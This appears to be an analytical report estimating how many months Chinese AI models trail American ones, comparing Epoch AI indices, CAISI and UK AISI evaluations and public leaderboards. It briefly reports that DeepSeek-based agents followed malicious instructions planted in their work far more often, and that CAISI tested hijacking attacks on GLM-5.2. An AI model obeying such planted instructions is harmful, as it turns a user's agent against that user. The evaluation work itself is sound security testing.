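There are several ways to find the date when the frontier was at a given score. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, came out on 19 May 2026 and scored 153.55 in the September data, more than any earlier Chinese model. That score falls between two American records: 153.06, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and 155.07, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. The leader in May was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.71.

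| Method | Frontier date | Gap on 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last day on which the American leader was no better | 10 December 2025 | 5.3 months |
| Straight line between the two nearest American records | 24 November 2025 | 5.8 months |
| Release of the last American record-holder that Qwen beat | 18 November 2025 | 6.0 months |
| Day on which Epoch AI's fitted trend reached Qwen's score | 4 November 2025 | 6.4 months |
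| Distance to the current leader, divided by 14 points a year | – | 7.0 months |

The same scores give a lag of between just over five months and seven months, depending on the method. The last-day method gives the shortest lag because the frontier stays flat between releases, so Gemini 3 Pro was still the best American model on 10 December. The trend line gives a longer lag because Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly below it, and the line reached Qwen's score more than five weeks before any real model did.

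Uncertainty about Qwen's score affects the estimated lag even more than the choice of method does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score runs from 151.9 to 155.6, which corresponds to a gap of 4.7 to 7.8 months on the trend line.

**Release dates.** Until a trailing country releases a better model, its gap grows by a day every day. Then it drops suddenly. To compare China with the United States, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and looks for the last time the American leader was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. With the September data, this rule gives the following result for two consecutive days in January 2026:

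- On 26 January, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.47. OpenAI's o3-pro, released the previous June, was 1.04 points better. The gap was 7.6 months.
- On 27 January, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.22. The first American model more than a point better was GPT-5, from August. The gap was 5.7 months.

If o3-pro had scored 0.05 points lower, it would have counted as equal to DeepSeek-V3.2, and the gap on 26 January would also have been 5.7 months. The margins of error on both scores are much larger than that. An average over many months is therefore more reliable than the gap on a single day.

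Evaluators can avoid these jumps by fitting a line through each country's record-setting models and measuring the distance between the lines. CAISI does this and starts with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models have been reasoning models since then.

The estimated lag depends on the trend's starting date because progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose about 11 points a year, compared with 14 on the trend since September 2024. An eight-point gap is almost nine months at the slower rate and about seven at the faster one.

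The two countries' lines may also have different slopes. If the American line rose by 14 points a year and the Chinese line by 12, the backward-looking gap would grow by 1.7 months every year, so any figure for the lag would apply only to a particular date.

### Why Epoch AI's estimates differ

Besides covering different models and periods, Epoch AI's published averages use different rules for when a trailing model has caught up.

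| Comparison | Period | Average gap | When a model has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Its score is no more than one point lower |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Its score is not significantly lower |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | It wins in at least 5% of simulations |
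| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 6 months | Its score is higher |

The 14-month maximum came in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

Applying the same one-point rule to the September 2026 scores updates China's average lag to about six months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.8 months. Those scores stop in mid-August, so they don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

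In 2023–25, the gap averaged three months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese models. The open-weight gap was shorter partly because some of the best open models were American. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, so the open-weight gap briefly closed, while the Chinese gap never fell below four months.

The rule for catching up was also looser. DeepSeek-V2 counted as level with GPT-4 because the difference between their scores was not statistically significant, which could be true even of a difference of several points.

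The method of averaging also made a difference. The October 2025 estimate weights every score level equally, so it is strongly affected by a model that jumps past many levels, while the China estimate weights every day equally, so it is strongly affected by a long wait for a new model.

Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models at four months in 2026, slightly larger than its earlier estimate of three. This is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind, because the earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days between the two estimates.

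For early 2026, Epoch AI reports an average gap of eight points between open and closed models, and a lag of four months. At 14 points a year, eight points should be a lag of about seven months. Most of the difference comes from the way Epoch AI handles uncertainty. It draws random samples from its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these simulations.

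For Kimi K2.5, this could change the gap from 5.7 months to 2.3. Its score of 148.2 was below GPT-5's 150.0, so a strict comparison on Kimi's release day gives the longer gap. If it beat GPT-5 and the slightly stronger GPT-5 Pro in 5% of the simulations, it would count as level with both, and the gap would start in mid-November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

The eight-point figure includes no such allowance because it is the average difference between the best scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the gap grew from four months to six. The remaining month is small enough to come from rounding and the irregular timing of releases.

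Under the looser rule, the less certain a trailing model's score is, the more easily the model counts as having caught up. Four months is therefore best read as a low estimate, and six months is the better single guess. Six months is also the average lag for Chinese models in the September data, which is expected because most of the best open models are Chinese.

Even the stricter figure may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, possibly because the developers of open models work harder to raise scores on public ones. American labs also hold back some of their strongest models.

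### Can one number describe a model?

The main objection to these methods is that a single score assumes a single underlying ability. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, in that it is meant to capture a broad capability that helps with many tasks. A specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

The assumption works well when models are far apart. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini on all eight tests that both took, from hacking to school mathematics. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one of its nine tests and scored lower on the other eight. If hacking, science and mathematics were unrelated abilities, such consistent results would be unlikely.

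The formula works less well when models are closer. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, 199 points above V4 Pro, so the formula gives Opus about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on each task. Yet V4 Pro beat Opus on four of the nine tests, though only by one to five percentage points. Some of those leads may be due to chance, but if a single ability determined the scores, Opus would have led on all nine.

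The lag in months can also depend on the subject. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, it fitted one scale to all its tests and another to hacking tests alone. The model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, but in hacking it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

One alternative is to measure several abilities separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that an average score depends on the benchmark as well as the model, so it is little help in predicting how the model will do on a particular task or a different test. The paper instead rates how much each task demands of different abilities, and uses those ratings to predict which tasks a model can solve. This describes a model more fully, but it wouldn't produce a single lag between two countries unless someone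 decided how much each ability matters.

The post *General capability* argues that a model's tendency to score well on benchmarks is a distorted reflection of its general capability, partly because people design benchmarks in response to existing models. An apparent acceleration in AI progress could then come from the tests rather than the models.

This is a serious problem for trend lines, which assume that a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. It matters much less for matching a model to an earlier one, because the tests only have to put the models in the right order. If the scale were stretched in some places and squeezed in others, Qwen3.7-Max would still fall between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and its gap would still be between five and six months.

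## What have government testers found?

The American and British governments test Chinese AI models and publish results. In the United States, CAISI does this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023.

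The two institutes' headline estimates place Chinese models released between April and June 2026 four to eight months behind the frontier, depending on the model and the kind of task.

### CAISI's evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the strongest DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

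Some of the tests measured security, which matters to a company choosing a model but doesn't show how far DeepSeek trailed in capability. Agents built on DeepSeek's updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1. The table gives scores in percent.

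| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 66 | 42 | 51 | 37 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 74 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 63 | 43 | 56 | 55 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90 | 86 | 89 | 89 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 88 | 78 | 83 | 82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 87 | 71 | 84 | 79 |
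| SMT 2025 | High-school mathematics | 92 | 82 | 93 | 86 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school mathematics | 92 | 73 | 84 | 78 |

"Modest" fairly describes the gains in software and general knowledge, but it fits the 14-point gain on CVE-Bench less well. Kimi also beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on seven of the eight tests, and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one. But it trailed Claude Opus 4 on both hacking tests and on SWE-Bench Verified. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so Kimi was more than five months behind on those tasks.

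In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, and that the trend lines through each country's best models were roughly eight months apart. The trend-line result depends less on how well CAISI measured V4 Pro, because the lines run through several models.

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai published the model's parameters. CAISI found that the model performed at the level of GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of six months, and at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, a gap of four months.

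CAISI's scores give little evidence that the gap shrank from eight months to six within one quarter, which would be a fast pace. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that have scores for both. On the eighth, a set of hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

CAISI had also changed its tests. The July assessment left out the abstract puzzles that had hurt V4 Pro in May, and this probably helped GLM-5.2. It also added a hacking test, ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 was far behind. Because the two figures come from different sets of tests, the two-month difference between them is weak evidence that the gap was shrinking.

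### The gap in hacking

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, UK AISI and CAISI released a joint test of the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores on ExploitBench of 32% for Kimi and 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

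The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable closed models.

Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because the way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few tests. Only ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, counted towards the score. If each task were pass or fail, a score of 32% would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. ExploitBench gives partial credit, which should narrow the margin somewhat. But all 41 tasks involve the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so they can't show whether Kimi is better or worse at other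 kinds of hacking.

A 44-point deficit is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American leaders. Estimating the gap in months from one benchmark is much harder.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published around the same time, does give a lag in months for two earlier Chinese models. UK AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with no hacking experience to problems for specialists with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task and ten runs on the simulated network.

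| | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (4 months) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (5 months) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more than 7 months) |

UK AISI summarises these results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is. On the network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out.

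The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 is fairly reliable, because CAISI also matched the model to Opus 4.6 using a different set of tasks. But the figure only measures how long GLM-5.2 took to catch up with earlier models. It had not caught up with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

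The gap was wider on long tasks because a model that gets stuck on one step may go no further. In the network attack, where each step depends on earlier ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Small differences in reliability also build up over many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish all 32 steps in 52% of attempts, compared with 19% for a model that succeeds 95% of the time. That three-point difference would be obvious in a 32-step attack but could easily go unnoticed in a test of 70 separate tasks.

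UK AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they could not keep a long plan going. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results.

### How the testers guard against error

CAISI fixes its list of benchmarks in advance and also runs Chinese models itself. It downloaded the parameters of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran both models on its own cloud servers, so it knew exactly which model it was testing, and its private questions never reached DeepSeek or Z.ai. CAISI can't do this with closed American models, so it has to send them questions over cloud services. This leaves a small risk, for the American models only, that private questions leak.

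CAISI gives every model the same token budget on most agentic tests. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so a simple count of tokens would penalise long jobs heavily. CAISI instead counts output tokens in full and new input tokens at 23%, then adds 2% of all input tokens, including those the model rereads. A run with 50,000 output tokens and 10 million input tokens, 100,000 of them new, would use 273,000 tokens of the budget.

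CAISI reproduced some of the developer's own scores for both models, which should catch a damaged copy of the model or a badly wrong setting. But it used only GPQA-Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, a mathematics contest. Models answer the questions on both tests directly, so a matching score doesn't prove that the model works properly as an agent with tools.

### GLM-5.3 and a test that went wrong

Japan's AI Safety Institute had a similar problem testing GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the parameters for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The institute published its results on 30 October, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the evaluation.

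GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not have scored on them. The institute then changed two settings that controlled whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, and a third that explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34.

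The table converts the scores to percentages and adds those from CAISI and Z.ai.

| Model | Japan, first run | Japan, corrected | CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 18 | 21 | 21 (early July) | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 52 | about 61 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33 | not rerun | 38 | – |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. Even so, the three results for the model are much closer to each other than to the faulty 4%. CAISI probably avoided the same fault in its earlier tests, because it followed the developers' recommendations for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, including to preserve the model's reasoning.

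GLM-5.3's scores are close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader measure, a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking, and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. ExploitBench may overstate the model's hacking ability because it rewards the later stages of an attack, where Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* reports the largest gains.

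CAISI's estimates of a six-month and an eight-month gap, and UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, date from May to July 2026. They compare Chinese models with the leading American models of the time, which did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Objections to the results

Outsiders can't check PortBench, CAISI's private software test, but the finding that Chinese models trail doesn't depend on it. GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview on the public ExploitBench, and the Japanese institute's corrected score for GLM-5.2 was almost identical to CAISI's. In software engineering, though, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 38 points on PortBench but only 14 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, so readers who don't trust PortBench have reason to think the software gap is smaller than CAISI's results suggest.

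A different criticism of CAISI's cost comparison for V4 Pro is that it used only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

UK AISI used a different comparison and found a much larger saving for V4 Pro than CAISI's maximum of 53%. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

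CAISI's choice makes sense for a buyer who wants V4 Pro's level of ability at the lowest price and is considering a cheap American model. But its filter could have excluded an American model that costs more per token and needs far fewer tokens, so its result doesn't show that V4 Pro was the cheapest option. UK AISI's figures are more useful to someone already paying for an older Claude model to do security work.

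Testers may also underestimate open-weight models by doing little to optimize them. Users can write agent software tailored to such a model or retrain it for a particular job. UK AISI did no special tuning and says its results are probably slightly too low for open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller than 4 to 7 months.

A larger token budget would not have closed the gap. UK AISI repeated the short tasks with 20 times as many tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, and each Chinese model still matched the same American models as before. The Japanese case shows that errors can be much more than slight, but that error came from a fault in the set-up, which the institute found by reading its records.

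The last objection is that CAISI is a government agency judging its own country's rivals. When it published the DeepSeek results in 2025, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has since become CAISSI, whose duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

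CAISI has published many results that favour Chinese models, which would be unlikely if these aims had distorted the scores. In 2025 it found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's, but in 2026 it found a DeepSeek model usually cheaper than its American rival. It reported that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's models had done badly on such tests the year before. Its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is higher than Z.ai's own score, though the best-of-three rule may explain the difference.

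UK AISI's agreement with CAISI on GLM-5.2 also supports CAISI's findings, but Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, estimates that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, close to the eight months CAISI estimated for V4 Pro.

National interest could still affect which subjects CAISI tests and how officials describe the results. Hacking is a natural priority for a security agency, and Chinese models have often done worst at it. Lutnick's phrase "far behind" reasonably described V3.1 on the two hacking tests, where it trailed GPT-5 by 29 and 34 points, but on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test, it trailed by less than one point.

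## Why do public leaderboards show a smaller gap?

Government testers put the Chinese models of spring 2026 four to eight months behind the frontier. The figures in the news sounded much smaller, with an American lead of 2.7% in March, 6% in June and about 3% in October. The March and October figures come from public leaderboards, websites that rank AI models and add new ones as they come out. A 3% lead can represent a lag just as long as the one the testers found.

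### How the main rankings work

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs on votes. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* explains that voters find out which models they have compared only after voting, and that a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. These work like chess ratings. If model A is *d* points above model B, its predicted share of the votes is

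1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On Arena, a 39-point lead means winning 56% of the votes, and a 174-point lead means winning 73%. A 400-point lead means tenfold odds on both Arena's and CAISI's scales, but Arena measures the odds of winning a vote, while CAISI measures the odds of solving a task. A model can win votes with a clearer or friendlier answer even when both models got the question right.

Artificial Analysis runs tests and averages the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights for version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index:

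| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, business software (5%); GDP.pdf, long documents (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks (15%); CritPt, physics (10%) |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual recall (15%); HLE-Diamond, very hard exam questions (10%) |

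Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its tests by hand, whereas Epoch AI derives its weights from a statistical fit. In Artificial Analysis's weighting, tests where models use tools count for 70% of the total, and tests with private tasks count for 60%.

LiveBench scores AI models out of 100 on questions, puzzles and other tasks. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news article, compares this to measuring human intelligence.

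### Where the percentages come from

The 2.7% is a gap in Arena ratings. According to Stanford HAI, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", and Fortune ran a similar headline, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026).

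A percentage of an Arena rating means very little, because the scale has an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 points would increase it to 8.4%, but neither change would affect Arena's predictions about votes.

Stanford HAI's figures allow a rough conversion of the 39-point gap into months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points is about five months, within the range Epoch AI has measured with its own index.

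The other two percentages come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The article says Chinese models held two places in LiveBench's ranking, but it gives no scores that would let a reader calculate the 6%.

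The October figure is easier to check. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, published it on 5 October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. 观察者网 gives the LiveBench scores: 81.1 for V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Lea called V4.1 Flash's performance comparable to that of the leading American systems but warned that such rankings change.

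China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the 3% alongside Stanford HAI's 2.7%. The two figures measure different things, although they look like repeated measurements of one. The 3% is a share of a test score, while the 2.7% is a share of a rating whose starting point is arbitrary.

### How 3% can be six months

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and every good model can do 80 of them. The best American model solves 86 and the best Chinese model solves 83, which is 3.5% fewer. On the 20 hard tasks, the American model solves six and the Chinese model solves three, which is half as many. If the best score has been rising by one task every two months, the Chinese model is six months behind.

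Converting the LiveBench gap into months requires knowing how fast the best score was rising. The gap looks larger when measured by points lost instead of points won. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's model.

A percentage gap can also shrink just because a test is becoming too easy for the models. Suppose the leader's odds of solving a task are always twice those of the trailing model. When the leader scores 60%, the trailing model scores 43%, which is 29% lower. When the leader scores 90%, the trailing model scores 82%, which is only 9% lower, although neither has gained on the other.

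This effect can't explain all of the fall that Bloomberg Intelligence reported, from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October. The October scores imply that the American model's odds of success were only 1.17 times the Chinese model's, and a ratio that small can't produce a 15% gap at any score level. Chinese models probably did catch up on the kind of tasks LiveBench tests, but they may not have caught up as much on others. Three weeks after Lea's report, DeepSeek's best downloadable model scored 32 on the revised Artificial Analysis index, 45% below Claude Opus 5.5's 58.

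Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the gap in both points and months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate a gap of about 4.4 months. That estimate is probably based mostly on older Chinese models, because METR had added few recent ones.

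### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Axios declared that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI" was gone. It cited Arena rankings in which Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding and placed ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in general text. Kimi K3's price was 40% lower than Opus 4.8's.

On the coding leaderboard, developers compare two models' attempts at the same web page. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi came first in six of the seven kinds of front-end work. But Moonshot AI acknowledged in its announcement that Kimi's overall performance still trailed that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) also placed Kimi behind both, giving it 57 points to Fable 5's 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59, and considered it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

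scaling01 then calculated Kimi's lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi was between Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old, so it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for the model, so scaling01 estimated one of 155.5 from the benchmark results available. That put Kimi more than five months behind.

Epoch AI's official score for Kimi K3 turned out higher, at 157.3 in its 1 September data (90% interval: 154.7 to 159.7). The table also includes the lag calculated from this score, measured to Kimi K3's release on 16 July.

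| Index and score | Lag, from the nearest American models | Lag, from fitted trends |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 57 | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI, estimated at 155.5 | 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| ECI, official score of 157.3 | 4.9 months | 5.1 months |

The higher score made little difference because Kimi stayed between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. Even at the top of its interval, Kimi would still have been about three months behind. The trend figures are not quite alike because scaling01 compared a Chinese trend line with an American one, while the 5.1-month figure counts from the day Epoch AI's frontier trend reached Kimi's score.

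scaling01 blames the weights for the difference between the indices. In July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi was very good at them. It took first place on AutomationBench-AA, for example, with 53%. A model that matched the leader on agent and coding tasks but trailed by ten points on everything else would be only 4.2 points behind on such an index. If those tasks had half the weight, it would be 7.1 points behind.

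The ECI uses a different mix of benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where Kimi did badly. Epoch AI explains that it learns more about a model's general capability from results on harder benchmarks. The ECI leaves out Arena's front-end ranking because the index's method needs scores between 0 and 1, and Arena's ratings have no upper limit.

Another reason is that the two indices rank Kimi's rivals differently. Kimi was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on both indices, with Opus 4.8 scoring 157.7 on the ECI. Opus 4.8 was at or near the top of the Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5 came out in June, but on the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored higher in March and GPT-5.5 Pro had moved four points ahead in April.

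OpenAI's Pro models use more computing power for each answer and cost more. Without them, Kimi would fall between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the ECI, and its lag would be 2.8 to 4.4 months. That is still longer than the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, but the five-month figure depends partly on counting the Pro models.

Small differences in how large the gap is today can lead to very different forecasts. Chinese models would overtake American models on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 if scaling01's trend lines held, but would never overtake them on the ECI.

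Overall, the evidence supports Axios on front-end coding but not on general capability. Axios also argued that Kimi could threaten the prices American labs can charge without being the best model, if enough companies prefer a near-frontier model that costs less and runs on their own computers.

### The case for leaderboards

Customers usually want a model to write a report or build a web page rather than solve research mathematics, so a leaderboard that tests such practical tasks may be more useful to them than a measure of general capability. scaling01 rejects the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of overall strength, but finds that its rankings match users' experience well and describes it as a measure of everyday usefulness.

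Arena's votes are even closer to ordinary use, because people judge answers to their own requests. A much more expensive model may win only slightly more of these votes. Arena lists Claude Fable 5 with a rating of 1,506 and a price of $40 per million tokens, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash with 1,475 and $0.21. At those ratings, Fable would win about 54 votes out of 100 against GLM, though it costs 190 times as much.

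Customers' choices seem to support this. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to 7 October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. That was the most of any model on the platform, and GLM-5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion.

But V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter although it ranked only sixth on LiveBench, so usage does not depend on ability alone. Price probably explains much of its popularity. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis from August that found Chinese labs were winning customers around the world on price, although the best American models still did better on benchmarks. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because customers can afford more tokens from them.

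On some paid work, the gap in ability is clear. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of its attempts, compared with 1.6% for the best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, and Kimi K3 passed none. The strict pass mark exaggerates the gap because nearly finished work counts the same as no work, but a firm that wants to hand over its tax work may need a pass mark that strict.

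### How labs can game the rankings

A lab that can test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result will get too high a rating. Suppose it enters ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of ten points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high, more than a third of the 39-point gap that Stanford HAI reported.

In a 2025 analysis summarised by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that unpublished variants may distort Arena's rankings in this way. They also found that some companies get more of Arena's data than others, and that training on this data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training on questions like Arena's.

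In the best-known accusation of benchmark gaming, critics said in 2025 that Meta, an American company, had used special variants of Llama 4 to climb the leaderboards and might have trained the model on test questions. Meta disputed this. Gaming makes the gap look smaller only if Chinese labs do more of it or do it better. Epoch AI's evidence that open-weight developers tune harder for benchmarks suggests that Chinese labs do more, but Kimi K3's second place on the private AA-Briefcase test suggests that gaming doesn't explain its place near the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

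### The rankings after the autumn releases

On 22 November 2026, the top ten models in Arena's text ranking all came from American labs (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and the tenth model had 1,501, so the best Chinese model was at least 26 points behind the leader. By the formula, Gemini would be expected to win at least 54% of votes between the two.

The same ranking shows that votes on everyday chat are a poor measure of progress at the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had 1,503 points, Claude Fable 5, from June, had 1,504, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November, had 1,502. On the ECI, Fable 5 is 7.5 points above Opus 4.6, or about six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If Arena's voters barely distinguish these models, a Chinese model six months behind Fable 5 could also lose hardly any votes because of the lag.

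The 3% gap on LiveBench is out of date as a comparison of the best models, because it predates Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in late October.

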